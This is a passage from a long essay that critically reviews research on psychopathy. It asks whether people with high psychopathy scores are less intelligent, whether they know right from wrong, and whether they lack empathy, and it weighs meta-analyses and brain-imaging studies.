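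The total psychopathy score combines traits that relate to intelligence in different ways. In the preprint, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues report that intelligence correlates at +.14 with the interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation, and at -.16 with the emotional ones, such as callousness and lack of remorse. The emotional traits matter most for the philosophical argument, and their negative correlation may give rationalists some support. But people one standard deviation higher on these traits would score only two or three IQ points lower on average, a difference that can hardly explain why someone feels nothing for a person he has robbed.

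The results also varied between studies much more than chance would explain. The correlation with total psychopathy was -.19 in samples of women and a statistically insignificant -.03 in samples of men. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues had not expected this difference, and they advise waiting to see whether other researchers find it too.

The difference between charm and impulsiveness may help explain why the myth of the clever psychopath has lasted. *Psychopathy, intelligence and conviction history*, a study of German offenders, found that those with strong interpersonal traits were more intelligent than those with strong antisocial traits, but less intelligent than those with few traits of either kind. A prison psychologist who saw that a smooth fraudster was cleverer than an impulsive robber could wrongly conclude that psychopaths in general are clever.

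Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, used stricter rules for including studies and got almost the same result for psychopathy, a correlation of -.075. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were about .02, too small to distinguish from zero. Michels found no link with interpersonal traits, so even the small advantage for charming manipulators is doubtful. He also questions why anyone expected an advantage, since people who try to manipulate others are not necessarily good at it, and he sees no convincing evidence that people with these traits get ahead.

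Michels found a stronger correlation when he pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people. It was -.32 in the combined data, but about -.1 within most of the studies. He suggests that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. Alternatively, the studies may have differed from one another in ways that had little to do with psychopathy. If one prison held men with low IQs and high psychopathy scores, and a clinic in another country had patients with high IQs and low scores, pooling them would produce a strong correlation even if there were none within either group. Michels trusts the larger meta-analysis more. Even with a correlation of -.32, about nine in 10,000 people with an IQ of 130 would have psychopathy scores in the top one per cent.

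The cleverest psychopaths may stay out of prison, and so out of much of this research. That could hide a positive link between intelligence and psychopathy among people who never get caught. O'Boyle and colleagues excluded prisoners and still found no sign of such a link. But studies outside prison often rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and skilled liars may not describe themselves truthfully, so researchers could still have missed it.

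### Why a correlation is not a guarantee

A single intelligent and callous person is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees moral motivation, and judging by these figures, there are probably many. The Swedish results do not support the claim, since most of the clever men made no recorded gift. Even a much stronger correlation would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

It is also uncertain whether greater ability would improve the conduct of someone who did not care about others. Ability may help a well-meaning man book his vaccination or remember to vote, but it could equally help the pension swindler keep her stories straight. Michels notes that researchers have often discussed whether intelligence changes the link between psychopathy and crime, but have not yet explored how intelligence and psychopathy together affect people's lives. The Swedish averages cannot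 settle this, because people with very high psychopathy scores are rare. If greater ability made those few men worse and everyone else slightly better, the figures for 1.2 million people would look almost the same as if it made everyone slightly better.

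## Do people with high psychopathy scores know right from wrong?

It is harder to find out whether a callous man knows that robbery is wrong than to measure his IQ, because if a psychologist asks him, he will probably say yes. Cleckley expected this answer. In a passage that Sackris quotes, he compares the patient to a colour-blind person and writes that the patient "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", but cannot realise that he doesn't. Psychologists have therefore looked for questions that a man could not answer correctly just by repeating what everyone says.

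### Blair's school stories

James Blair made the best-known attempt to test this in 1995. He gave ten psychopathic men in a psychiatric hospital the moral/conventional task, which psychologists had designed for children. Each man heard eight short stories about school. Dolan and Fullam reused the stories and list them in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010). In four of them, a child hits someone, knocks someone over, smashes the school piano or takes another child's bag. In the others, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission and a child turns his back on the teacher. The men had to say whether each act was OK, how bad it was on a scale from 1 to 10, and why. Last, and most important, they had to say whether the act would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it.

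Blair's theory predicts that a man who has never been troubled by other people's crying will say hitting is fine if the teacher allows it.

Six of the ten men did fail to draw the distinction. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that they tended to deny that any of the acts was acceptable, whoever allowed it. They therefore treated talking in class as if it were like hitting, whereas the theory predicted that they would treat hitting as if it were like talking in class.

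The men wanted to get out of hospital, and Blair suggested that they were trying to show they had learned society's rules. Because they couldn't tell which rules were the serious ones, they condemned everything to be safe.

This may be right, but a man who knew the difference might have done the same, just as a learner driver may make a show of checking every mirror on his test even though he knows which one matters. The men's explanations are better evidence for Blair's view, because they were less likely than the comparison group to mention the victim's welfare. If they were trying to look good, they could easily have said "because it would hurt him", but this apparently occurred to them less often.

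With so few men, however, one or two different answers could have changed the result. Sackris adds that Blair identified the psychopaths from their files and left out four of the PCL-R's 20 items. Their average score, adjusted for the missing items, was 31.6, so some may have scored below the usual threshold of 30.

Sackris also writes that attempts to repeat the result have failed "without exception", which goes too far. Dolan and Fullam describe two studies in which Blair found that children with psychopathic traits told the two kinds of act apart as well as other children did under the normal rules, but less well when the teacher lifted the rules.

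Dolan and Fullam's own study tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18, all in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. Again, psychopathic traits made no difference to the distinction the boys drew under the normal rules. When the teacher lifted the rules, the 45 boys with the highest scores drew less of a distinction than the 31 in the middle group. This only partly supports Blair's theory, which suggests that the difference should be clearest between the highest and lowest scorers.

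The boys with high scores also judged both kinds of act more permissible than the boys with low scores did. This was the opposite of Blair's men, who had erred towards strictness. Dolan and Fullam kept the answers confidential from the institutions' staff, so the boys had little to gain by sounding strict. This fits the idea that Blair's men were pretending to be strict, though the boys were also younger and in a different kind of institution.

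### Making prisoners choose

A moral test is better if people can't look good by condemning everything. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them to pick out which ones. A prisoner who put every act in the same category would get half of them wrong.

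Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners told moral wrongs from broken conventions, but some parts of the PCL-R did, and so did IQ. The more intelligent prisoners did better, which gives the rationalist a little support. But intelligence may only have helped them follow the instructions, which are harder than those for the children's version.

A weakness of the new method is that it tells prisoners that half of the acts are wrong regardless of any rule. A prisoner can then guess which acts other people would put in that half, without having any view of his own. Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong, which seems about right.

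Younger offenders may be different. *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits who sorted the two kinds of wrong correctly but considered the moral wrongs less serious than other people did. The article suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may just get better at giving socially acceptable answers.

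### Would you push him?

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which people must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch but not push the man, although both acts kill one person and save five. One explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets us. If so, people who have weaker emotional reactions should be more willing to push.

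People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are indeed more willing. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser tested whether the same is true of psychopathic offenders. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 men with no criminal convictions. Seven dilemmas were impersonal, like the switch, and 14 were personal, like the footbridge. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders, which supports the view that their emotional responses were unusually weak.

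All three groups were more willing to cause the impersonal harms than the personal ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. They concluded that normal emotion is not necessary for normal judgements about such dilemmas. In their view, psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but do not care about it.

A comparison between 14 men and 23 could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. The psychopathic offenders were on average more willing to cause harm in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, and in four of those eight the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. Answers varied so much within each group that these differences could easily be due to chance, but the results do not prove that the groups judge alike.

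Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you do it?", which is a poor way to find out whether someone knows that an act is wrong. A thief could truthfully answer yes to "Would you steal this?" and still think that stealing is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment in which 102 students judged whether it was acceptable to harm someone for a greater good and said whether they would do it themselves. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional traits, were more willing to do it but no more likely to call it acceptable.

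This is what we would expect if such people know right from wrong but don't care, so it supports the Dutch study's title better than that study's own results do. But these were students who rated themselves on a questionnaire, and few of them were probably much like the men in the forensic centre. The two results also conflict, because the students with psychopathic traits gave unusual answers to "Would you do it?" while the psychopathic offenders gave ordinary ones.

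Trolley problems have a more basic flaw as a test of moral knowledge. A utilitarian can argue that you should push the man, because five deaths are worse than one, so a psychopathic prisoner who agrees may not be mistaken. He may also have reached that answer without thinking about the five people, just because he doesn't mind pushing.

### The sugar in the chemical plant

In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (2012), Young, Koenigs and colleagues used simpler cases. In one of their 48 stories, Grace is touring a chemical plant with a friend, who asks for sugar in her coffee. Grace adds white powder from a container labelled "sugar", but the powder is a poison that a scientist left behind, and her friend dies. In another version, the container is labelled "toxic" and Grace believes it when she adds the powder, but the powder is sugar and her friend is fine.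 In the other two versions the label is correct, and Grace either deliberately kills her friend or just sweetens the coffee.

The participants were white male prisoners in Wisconsin. Twenty scored 30 or higher on the PCL-R, and another 25 scored 20 or lower. The two groups had almost the same average IQ, about 102. Each man read one version of every story and rated what the person did from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). These are the average ratings.

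| What happened | High psychopathy scores | Low psychopathy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intended and done | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Harm intended but not done | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Harm done by accident | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm intended or done | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The groups agreed closely about everything except the accidents, which the high scorers judged more leniently in 37 of the 48 stories. Young and colleagues think that most people have conflicting reactions to an accident. We know that Grace meant no harm, but her friend's death still makes us feel that she did something bad. On their account, psychopathic men feel less about the death, so they judge her by her innocent intention.

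The explanation is plausible, but the ratings for deliberate acts don't fit it very well. When Grace meant to poison her friend, both groups rated this about one point worse if the friend died than if she lived (1.37 versus 2.40 for the high scorers, and 1.40 versus 2.41 for the low scorers). If the high scorers were generally less sensitive to a victim's death, we might expect it to make less difference to them here too. Perhaps it does, but the scale couldn't show it because both groups rated deliberate killing close to the bottom.

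The difference over accidents was also barely statistically significant. Another 19 prisoners with intermediate psychopathy scores rated accidents much as the low scorers did. Across all 64 men, the correlation between psychopathy scores and leniency about accidents was .22, which could be due to chance.

Young and colleagues present the result as direct evidence of abnormal moral judgement. The judgement may be abnormal, but it is hard to call it ignorant. Grace read the label and had no reason to doubt it, so the prisoner who says that she did nothing wrong has a good case. Kant would probably have agreed with him. These men also condemned murder and attempted murder as strongly as the other prisoners did, which matters more to the question of whether they can tell right from wrong.

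### What a correlation of .16 means for one person

The individual studies are small and disagree, so it makes sense to combine them. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. These used dilemmas like the trolley problem and tests based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, but not the moral/conventional task.

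In Kohlberg's most famous story, a man called Heinz has a dying wife and cannot afford the drug that might save her. Participants decide whether he should steal it, but their score depends on their reasons, whichever option they choose. They score low if they think mainly about whether Heinz will go to prison, and high if they appeal to a universal principle, such as the value of human life.

People with higher psychopathy scores were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several, with a correlation of .16. They also did slightly worse on the Kohlberg tests, with a correlation of .10. The abstract presents both results as statistically significant, but the second was not significant on its own.

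Suppose a man has a psychopathy score two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 per cent of people. If the scores follow a bell curve, then with a correlation of .16 he has a 63 per cent chance of being more willing than average to make the sacrifice. With a correlation of .10, he has a 58 per cent chance of doing worse than average on the Kohlberg tests. Both figures would be 50 per cent for a man with an average psychopathy score. Even an extreme score therefore predicts very little about how someone will answer, and a judge who assumed such a man could not reason about Heinz would often be wrong.

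Even these small correlations may be too high. The average was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones. This gap could be due to chance, but researchers may also be less likely to publish studies that find no correlation. The larger correlation also depends on treating every decision to sacrifice one person to save five as a sign of a moral deficit, which a utilitarian would dispute.

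On the other hand, unreliable tests can make a real correlation look weaker than it is. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, gave 191 undergraduates a set of dilemmas, and the internal consistency of the answers was only .54, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent. That much noise would make a true correlation look about a quarter smaller. If all the dilemma tests were this unreliable, the true correlation would be about .22 instead of .16, which is still far too weak to suggest that people with high psychopathy scores can't tell right from wrong.

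Undergraduates who described themselves as more selfish and manipulative did somewhat worse on the Kohlberg test, with a correlation of −.29 on one of its measures. Controlling for verbal intelligence weakened the correlation only to −.26, so their lower scores were not just a result of being less good with words.

A bigger problem is that most participants in the meta-analysis were students or members of the public. Only two of the dilemma studies used the PCL-R, and they had 80 participants between them. One was the Dutch study. The other found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to accept impersonal harms, such as flipping the switch, whereas a theory about the horror of pushing someone would predict a difference for personal harms.

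*Rational, emotional, or both?*, a later study of criminal offenders, again found no meaningful link between total PCL-R scores and moral decisions. But when the researchers looked at groups of psychopathic traits separately, they found links in different directions. If coldness makes a man more willing to sacrifice someone and impulsiveness makes him less willing, for example, the two could cancel out in his total score, so an average effect near zero does not prove that none of the traits matters.

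Marshall and colleagues also found that people with higher psychopathy scores considered harm (−.26) and fairness (−.17) less relevant when deciding whether something is wrong. These correlations are larger than the ones for the dilemmas, but they are weaker evidence about whether people know right from wrong, because someone who says that suffering isn't very relevant to his moral decisions may still know that other people think it is.

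In a 2013 review, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found no evidence that psychopaths have severe deficits in moral cognition. In 2020 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and went further. Sackris quotes their conclusion that people diagnosed with psychopathy seem "equally capable" of making moral judgements.

Sackris mentions an exception, a 2016 brain-imaging study in which psychopathic participants were more likely than others to label wrong acts "not wrong". Young and colleagues also cite evidence that psychopathic people reason less well about social contracts and safety rules. The word "severe" in Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is therefore important. The experiments make it unlikely that most people with high psychopathy scores cannot tell right from wrong, but they do not rule out smaller differences, especially in how much weight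 these people give to a victim's suffering.

### Is there a moral faculty to damage?

Sackris thinks that researchers have had such trouble finding the deficit because a person cannot lose moral judgement while the rest of their reasoning stays sound. He argues that this could happen only if people had a part of the brain or a set of emotions specifically for moral judgement, and current evidence suggests that we have neither.

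To support the claim about the brain, Sackris points to inconsistent findings in the imaging research. Researchers have linked psychopathy to the amygdala, to several regions of the frontal lobe and to the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. One meta-analysis found reduced activity in the amygdala, but a later one that covered 16 of the same publications did not. Sackris also cites Joshua Greene, who compares the mind to a camera with automatic and manual settings. We have quick intuitions and slow reasoning, and we use both for moral problems and everything else.

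He makes a similar point about emotions. If we decide what to do partly by noticing how we feel, a person with weak emotions should find it hard to choose a meal or a shirt. Damasio described a woman who stopped speaking after a brain injury and later explained that nothing had "mattered" to her. Psychopaths are not like this. The traits scored on the PCL-R include impulsivity and promiscuity, which suggests that psychopaths want many things.

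The argument's first step is flawed. A colour-blind cook may be bad at picking ripe strawberries and good at everything else in the kitchen, but this does not mean that other cooks have a special faculty for strawberries. He judges strawberries and soup with the same mind. He lacks some colour information, which matters more for strawberries than for soup.

Moral judgement could depend on distress at other people's suffering in the same way, even though this feeling may also help a nurse notice that a patient needs a painkiller, or a comedian see that a joke has gone too far. A man without it might judge cruelty oddly but make everyday decisions without trouble.

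Sackris would reply that emotions are not separate enough for a person to lack just one. He draws on a theory that we build them all from the same general ingredients, by interpreting our bodily feelings in light of the situation. If the theory is true, such a selective loss is harder to explain. But two people can have the same ingredients and learn to interpret them differently. Two men's stomachs may turn when they see a child crying, and one may take the feeling as pity while the other takes it as irritation. Sackris himself describes an experiment in which Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic men reacted less than other men to pictures of crying faces, but just as much to pictures of a snake and a shark. If the result is reliable, it is the kind of selective difference that his argument is supposed to rule out.

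At most, the argument should make us doubt that a moral deficit would be confined to morality, and it gives researchers a good reason to stop looking for a single damaged moral region. It doesn't show that a selective moral deficit is impossible, so we have to rely mostly on experiments to find out whether people with high psychopathy scores have one. If Young's prisoners had rated murder and sweetening coffee the same, we would have had to conclude that something was wrong with their moral judgement, even if no single part of the brain is responsible for moral judgement.

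Sackris is more convincing when he questions the tests. A good deal of evidence indicates that ordinary people do not treat all moral wrongs as having the features the moral/conventional task assumes, such as being wrong at every time and place. If people without psychopathic traits are inconsistent in how they distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, a psychopath who distinguishes them in an unusual way has not necessarily failed to understand morality.

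### Knowing the words

Anyone who still agrees with Cleckley can say that the prisoners' correct answers prove very little. A man blind from birth can tell you that tomatoes are red, because he has heard other people say so. Perhaps psychopaths know that murder is wrong in the same way. Prinz believes something like this, and writes in a passage that Sackris quotes that psychopaths "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't".

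Unfamiliar cases can test this idea. The blind man cannot tell you the colour of a fruit he has never come across. Similarly, a psychopath who had only memorised a list of wrongs should be unable to judge an act that is not on the list. Few people are taught by their parents how to judge a case of mislabelled sugar in a chemical plant. Young's high scorers still distinguished the poisoner from the friend who made a mistake, so they cannot have been relying on a list.

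They may have learned a general rule, such as "it is wrong to hurt people on purpose", and worked out what it implied for Grace. But if a man can apply a rule correctly to dozens of cases he has never heard of, it is hard to say what he has failed to understand. A defender of Cleckley could answer that he doesn't know the point of the rule, and cite Blair's patients, who seldom mentioned the victim when they explained why an act was wrong. That evidence is less persuasive because it comes from only ten men.

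It may also help to ask people separately about their own standards and other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found various acts acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits misunderstand what society accepts, their answers should be unusual in both groups. If they understand it but disagree, their answers should be unusual only when they speak for themselves. The results suggested that both explanations were partly true.

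None of these methods deals with lying, and pathological lying is one of the items on the PCL-R. Paying prisoners for accuracy might help. Researchers could describe 50 unfamiliar acts, ask the prisoners to predict how a panel of ordinary people had judged each one and what reasons the panel had given, and pay them for each correct prediction. A man who cared nothing about right and wrong would still have a reason to try, and he could not earn more by pretending to be good. The prisoners could also predict the panel's views on something with no moral content, such as which jokes are funny, to show whether any difficulty was specific to morality.

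If the high scorers did worse than other prisoners of the same IQ, and only on the moral cases, Cleckley's view would look much stronger. If they did just as well on those cases, they would have moral competence.

Prinz and the internalists could still deny that a man who predicted every verdict and didn't care had made a moral judgement. That disagreement is about what counts as a moral judgement, rather than what psychopaths can work out, so no test score will settle it. The pension swindler could pass the test, collect her winnings and use what she had learned about the panel to write a more persuasive letter to the next widow she tried to defraud.

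## Do people with high psychopathy scores lack empathy, or not use it?

The man who robbed a petrol station for beer money must have known that he was hurting the attendant. Sentimentalists such as Nichols would say that this knowledge did not stop him because the attendant's pain did not distress him. He may have been incapable of such distress, or capable of it but too intent on the money to feel any. Or he may have felt about as much distress as any other robber would, in which case psychologists have exaggerated how different he is.

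The argument from psychopathy works best if the robber was incapable of feeling for the attendant. If he could have but didn't, we still have to explain why. If he felt as much as other robbers do, a lack of feeling cannot be what sets psychopaths apart.

### How big is the difference?

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 studies with 142,692 participants. People with high psychopathy scores averaged 0.40 standard deviations lower in affective empathy than people with low scores, and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy. The two groups overlap a lot. If affective empathy follows a bell curve in both, about a third of the high scorers have more of it than the average low scorer.

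Antisocial groups showed the opposite pattern after the researchers removed people with high psychopathy scores where possible. These groups scored 0.43 standard deviations below other people in cognitive empathy but only 0.11 below in affective empathy. So ordinary offenders may be more likely to misread their victims, while psychopathic offenders may be more likely to read their victims correctly and not care. But this contrast did not appear when the researchers correlated antisocial behaviour with empathy across whole samples, most from the general public.

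*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) covers only tests of cognitive empathy with right and wrong answers. In one such test, people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In another, they hear about someone who makes a tactless remark and have to spot the mistake. Across 42 studies and 7,463 people, those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on these tests.

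The table shows what these correlations imply for a man whose psychopathy score is two standard deviations above average, if all the scores follow a bell curve.

| | Correlation with psychopathy | His chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy (Campos and colleagues) | −.29 | 73% |
| Cognitive empathy, all measures (Campos and colleagues) | −.19 | 65% |
| Cognitive empathy, tasks only (Song and colleagues) | −.13 | 60% |

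Song and colleagues found a correlation of −.11 among prisoners and psychiatric patients, which could be due to chance, and −.17 among members of the public. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differ. The deficit is small in both groups, which helps explain how someone like the pension swindler can have the cognitive empathy she needs to commit fraud.

The figure for affective empathy is larger but less trustworthy, because it comes mostly from questionnaires. A student who agrees on a psychopathy questionnaire that other people's troubles don't bother him is unlikely to say on an empathy questionnaire that they upset him. A correlation between such answers shows little more than that people answer consistently. Campos and colleagues found much weaker links in studies that used tasks instead. When they left out questionnaires designed specifically to measure callousness,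 the link between affective empathy and the emotional and interpersonal traits barely changed. But general psychopathy questionnaires usually cover callousness too, so leaving out the specialized ones only partly removes the problem.

Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, got similar results from 72 articles, with correlations of −.29 for concern about others and −.22 for taking their perspective. They included only studies that used a particular empathy questionnaire. It was also the most common one in the studies Campos and colleagues combined, so the agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks.

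Physical reactions are harder to fake. In *Can psychopaths change?*, Gillespie describes a study in which researchers measured the pupils of prisoners with a history of violence as they looked at pictures of faces. Pupils widen when people are aroused. Men who reported more psychopathic traits showed less change in pupil size when they saw frightened faces. This is some evidence of a weaker emotional response, though a frightened face can startle a person without making them feel sorry for anyone.

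### Not knowing what you feel

Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own feelings, is one possible explanation for weaker empathy. Someone who has never learned to recognise the tightness in his chest as fear may not connect it with the fear he sees in another person's face.

Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, gave questionnaires to 315 members of the public and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits reported less empathy and more alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. In a statistical model, alexithymia accounted for about a quarter of the link between psychopathy and empathy in the public and almost half in the patients.

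But the study measured everything at the same time, so we can't tell from the model which trait causes which. A man who never thinks about feelings may have only a vague sense of his own and little interest in other people's. Questionnaires are also an awkward way to ask about feelings when people have trouble identifying them.

The patients' answers give another reason for caution. Patients scored much higher on psychopathy than the public, yet rated themselves no lower in empathy after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. Burghart and colleagues suggest that treatment may have improved the patients' emotional skills or taught them to pretend. Their answers about concern for others were also inconsistent, with a reliability of .49 out of a possible 1.

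### Asking people to empathise

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues tested whether asking psychopathic offenders to empathize could overcome their lack of empathy. The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) describes how they scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people in three stages.

First, the participants watched films of two people touching each other's hands in a loving, painful, dismissive or neutral way. Then they watched the films again, and this time the researchers asked them to empathise with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in the same ways to find which parts of each person's brain responded to real touch. The researchers could then check whether the same parts responded to the films.

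When the offenders simply watched, brain areas involved in movement, emotion and touch responded less than in the control group. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can empathise but do so less automatically.

Most earlier experiments could not have shown this, because they measured only how psychopathic people react when left to themselves, not what they are capable of. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that researchers had usually just asked people to look at pictures and recorded their reactions.

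It is less clear what the offenders felt when they tried to empathise. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls Meffert's interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. The brain areas that respond when someone hurts your hand may also respond when you vividly imagine it, and a torturer could vividly imagine his prisoner's pain without feeling any sympathy. With only 18 offenders, the researchers could also have missed a difference that remained.

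Another brain-imaging study from the same year suggests the opposite. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. The men looked at pictures of painful injuries and imagined that they were happening either to themselves or to someone else. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports that in the high scorers, areas associated with empathy responded when they imagined their own pain but not another person's. When they imagined another person's pain, activity increased in the ventral striatum instead. This area often responds to rewards, but it is also active in many other situations, so the result doesn't establish that the men enjoyed the thought.

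Different instructions may explain the conflict. Meffert's participants tried to feel what someone else was feeling, whereas Decety's prisoners imagined an injury happening to someone else, which a person can do without much feeling. A smaller study by Nathan Arbuckle and Matthew Shane, which Burghart and Mier describe, fits this explanation. When 22 parolees were asked to increase their concern for people in pain, brain activity rose in areas linked to affective empathy, even among the men with high PCL-R scores. The question remains unsettled because nobody has given both instructions to the same large group of prisoners.

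Something similar seems to happen with cognitive empathy. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites several studies in which people with psychopathic traits took someone's perspective as well as others did when a task required it, but less well when it did not. In one of these, by Lindsey Drayton and colleagues, prisoners saw a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls and had to say how many dots they themselves could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure can see a different number, even though its view is irrelevant. The figure's view interfered less with psychopathic prisoners' answers, but they could work out what it saw when asked to.

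People who can empathise may fail to do so because they don't notice the other person's distress while they are pursuing something else. This would resemble what happened in Newman's card game, where psychopathic prisoners did better once they had to pause. On this explanation, the petrol station robber might have felt for the attendant if something had made him stop and look.

Gillespie mentions another possibility, that such people lack the motivation to empathise. This is plausible, but it makes empathy less useful as an explanation of their callousness. If they hurt people because they don't feel for them, and don't feel for them because they don't care enough to try, we have assumed the callousness we set out to explain. The pension swindler might be able to imagine a widow's grief vividly, but she has a reason not to, because it would make it harder for her to defraud people.

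### What 182 significant results can tell us

Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* that there is little evidence that people with high psychopathy scores have a different capacity for empathy. They reviewed 66 studies, most of them involving offenders, with 5,711 participants in total. Assessors had scored the participants on Hare's checklist or a version of it, and the participants had filled in empathy questionnaires or taken tests such as naming the emotion in a photograph of a face. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the studies reported 1,672 effects, of which 182 (10.89 per cent) were statistically significant.

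If psychopathy had nothing to do with empathy, we would expect about 84 of the 1,672 results to be significant by chance, which is five per cent, the rate the usual threshold allows. More than twice as many were significant. If the tests had been independent, chance would almost never have produced so many.

But the tests were not independent, because each study contributed about 25 on average, often from the same people. If one prison happened to have unusually cold high scorers, a dozen related tests might all come out significant. This makes a total of 182 significant results less surprising, but the number expected by chance is still 84. Larsen and colleagues suspect that the significant results came from flexible analysis, in which researchers try several ways of analysing their data. Flexible analysis could produce an excess like this one, but so could a real difference.

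The 1,490 non-significant results are also weaker evidence than they look, because small studies often miss small effects. Song and colleagues found a correlation of −.126 and calculated that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The studies in Larsen's review had 87 participants on average. A study of that size has only about a 21 per cent chance of detecting such a correlation, so most would find nothing significant even if the correlation were real.

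If every test had involved 87 people, a true correlation of about −.08 would make roughly 10.89 per cent of the results significant. So would a correlation of −.126 in a little over a third of the tests and zero in the rest. We therefore cannot tell from this percentage whether psychopathy is weakly related to everything the tests measured or more strongly related to only some of it. The percentage is still evidence against the popular picture of psychopaths as people without empathy, because almost every study of 87 people would have detected a true correlation as strong as −.5.

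Larsen and colleagues' better argument is that 89.29 per cent of the results in high-powered studies were non-significant, compared with 81.45 per cent in low-powered ones. A real effect should show up more often in studies with more power, so the reverse pattern suggests that some of the positive results were false. However, a study with enough power to detect a large effect may still miss a small one. At most 14 of the 66 studies can have had 388 participants, and that would leave about five for each of the other 52.

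A simple count also ignores the size of each effect, which a meta-analysis would estimate. The reviewers, quoted by Palo Alto University, said they did not do one because more than a third of the studies left out necessary statistics and over a fifth of the test results were never reported, so about half of the data would have been missing or guessed. Campos and colleagues similarly left out 117 studies that did not give enough information. If researchers reported disappointing results less carefully than other results, Campos and colleagues' average is too high.

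Total scores may hide differences too. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019) combined studies of how male offenders respond to threats. Their responses had almost no correlation with total psychopathy scores (−.05) but a correlation of −.22 with the emotional and interpersonal traits. Empathy could show the same pattern, since a man can get a high total on the checklist mainly for his criminal record and impulsiveness.

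Prisoners also have reasons to exaggerate their empathy that students answering anonymously do not. Questionnaires may therefore make the link between psychopathy and low empathy look too strong among students and too weak among prisoners. People with high psychopathy scores probably feel somewhat less for others on average, but the difference is much smaller than clinicians have assumed.

Larsen and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise clinicians. Courts may treat an assessor's rating of an offender's empathy as a fact about what the offender can feel. A parole board should not infer from a psychopathy score of 31 that a man is incapable of pity when independent tests barely distinguish him from other prisoners.

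### Brain scans that disagree

Researchers also disagree about brain scans, which might seem to avoid the problem of dishonest answers. They disagree partly about the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, where the two halves meet, that is active when people think about themselves or others. In 2018, Timm Poeppl and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that this area was less active in people with psychopathic traits. They thought this might contribute to a lack of empathy and remorse. In 2020, Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs did a similar analysis and found that the area was more active. They suggested that psychopathic people fail to reduce its activity when a task requires their attention elsewhere.

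Either explanation would seem reasonable if we knew only one of the results. Deming and Koenigs also included only studies that searched the whole brain, leaving out those that examined an area chosen in advance.

They later joined Larsen and others in a broader review, *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), which examined 101 studies of this area and two neighbouring ones, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4 per cent found no significant relationship with psychopathy, and the significant results were widely scattered within the region. This is a problem for theories that trace psychopathy to damage or weak activity in one of these areas. But in this review, the studies with more statistical power found slightly fewer null results, as we would expect if some small differences were real.

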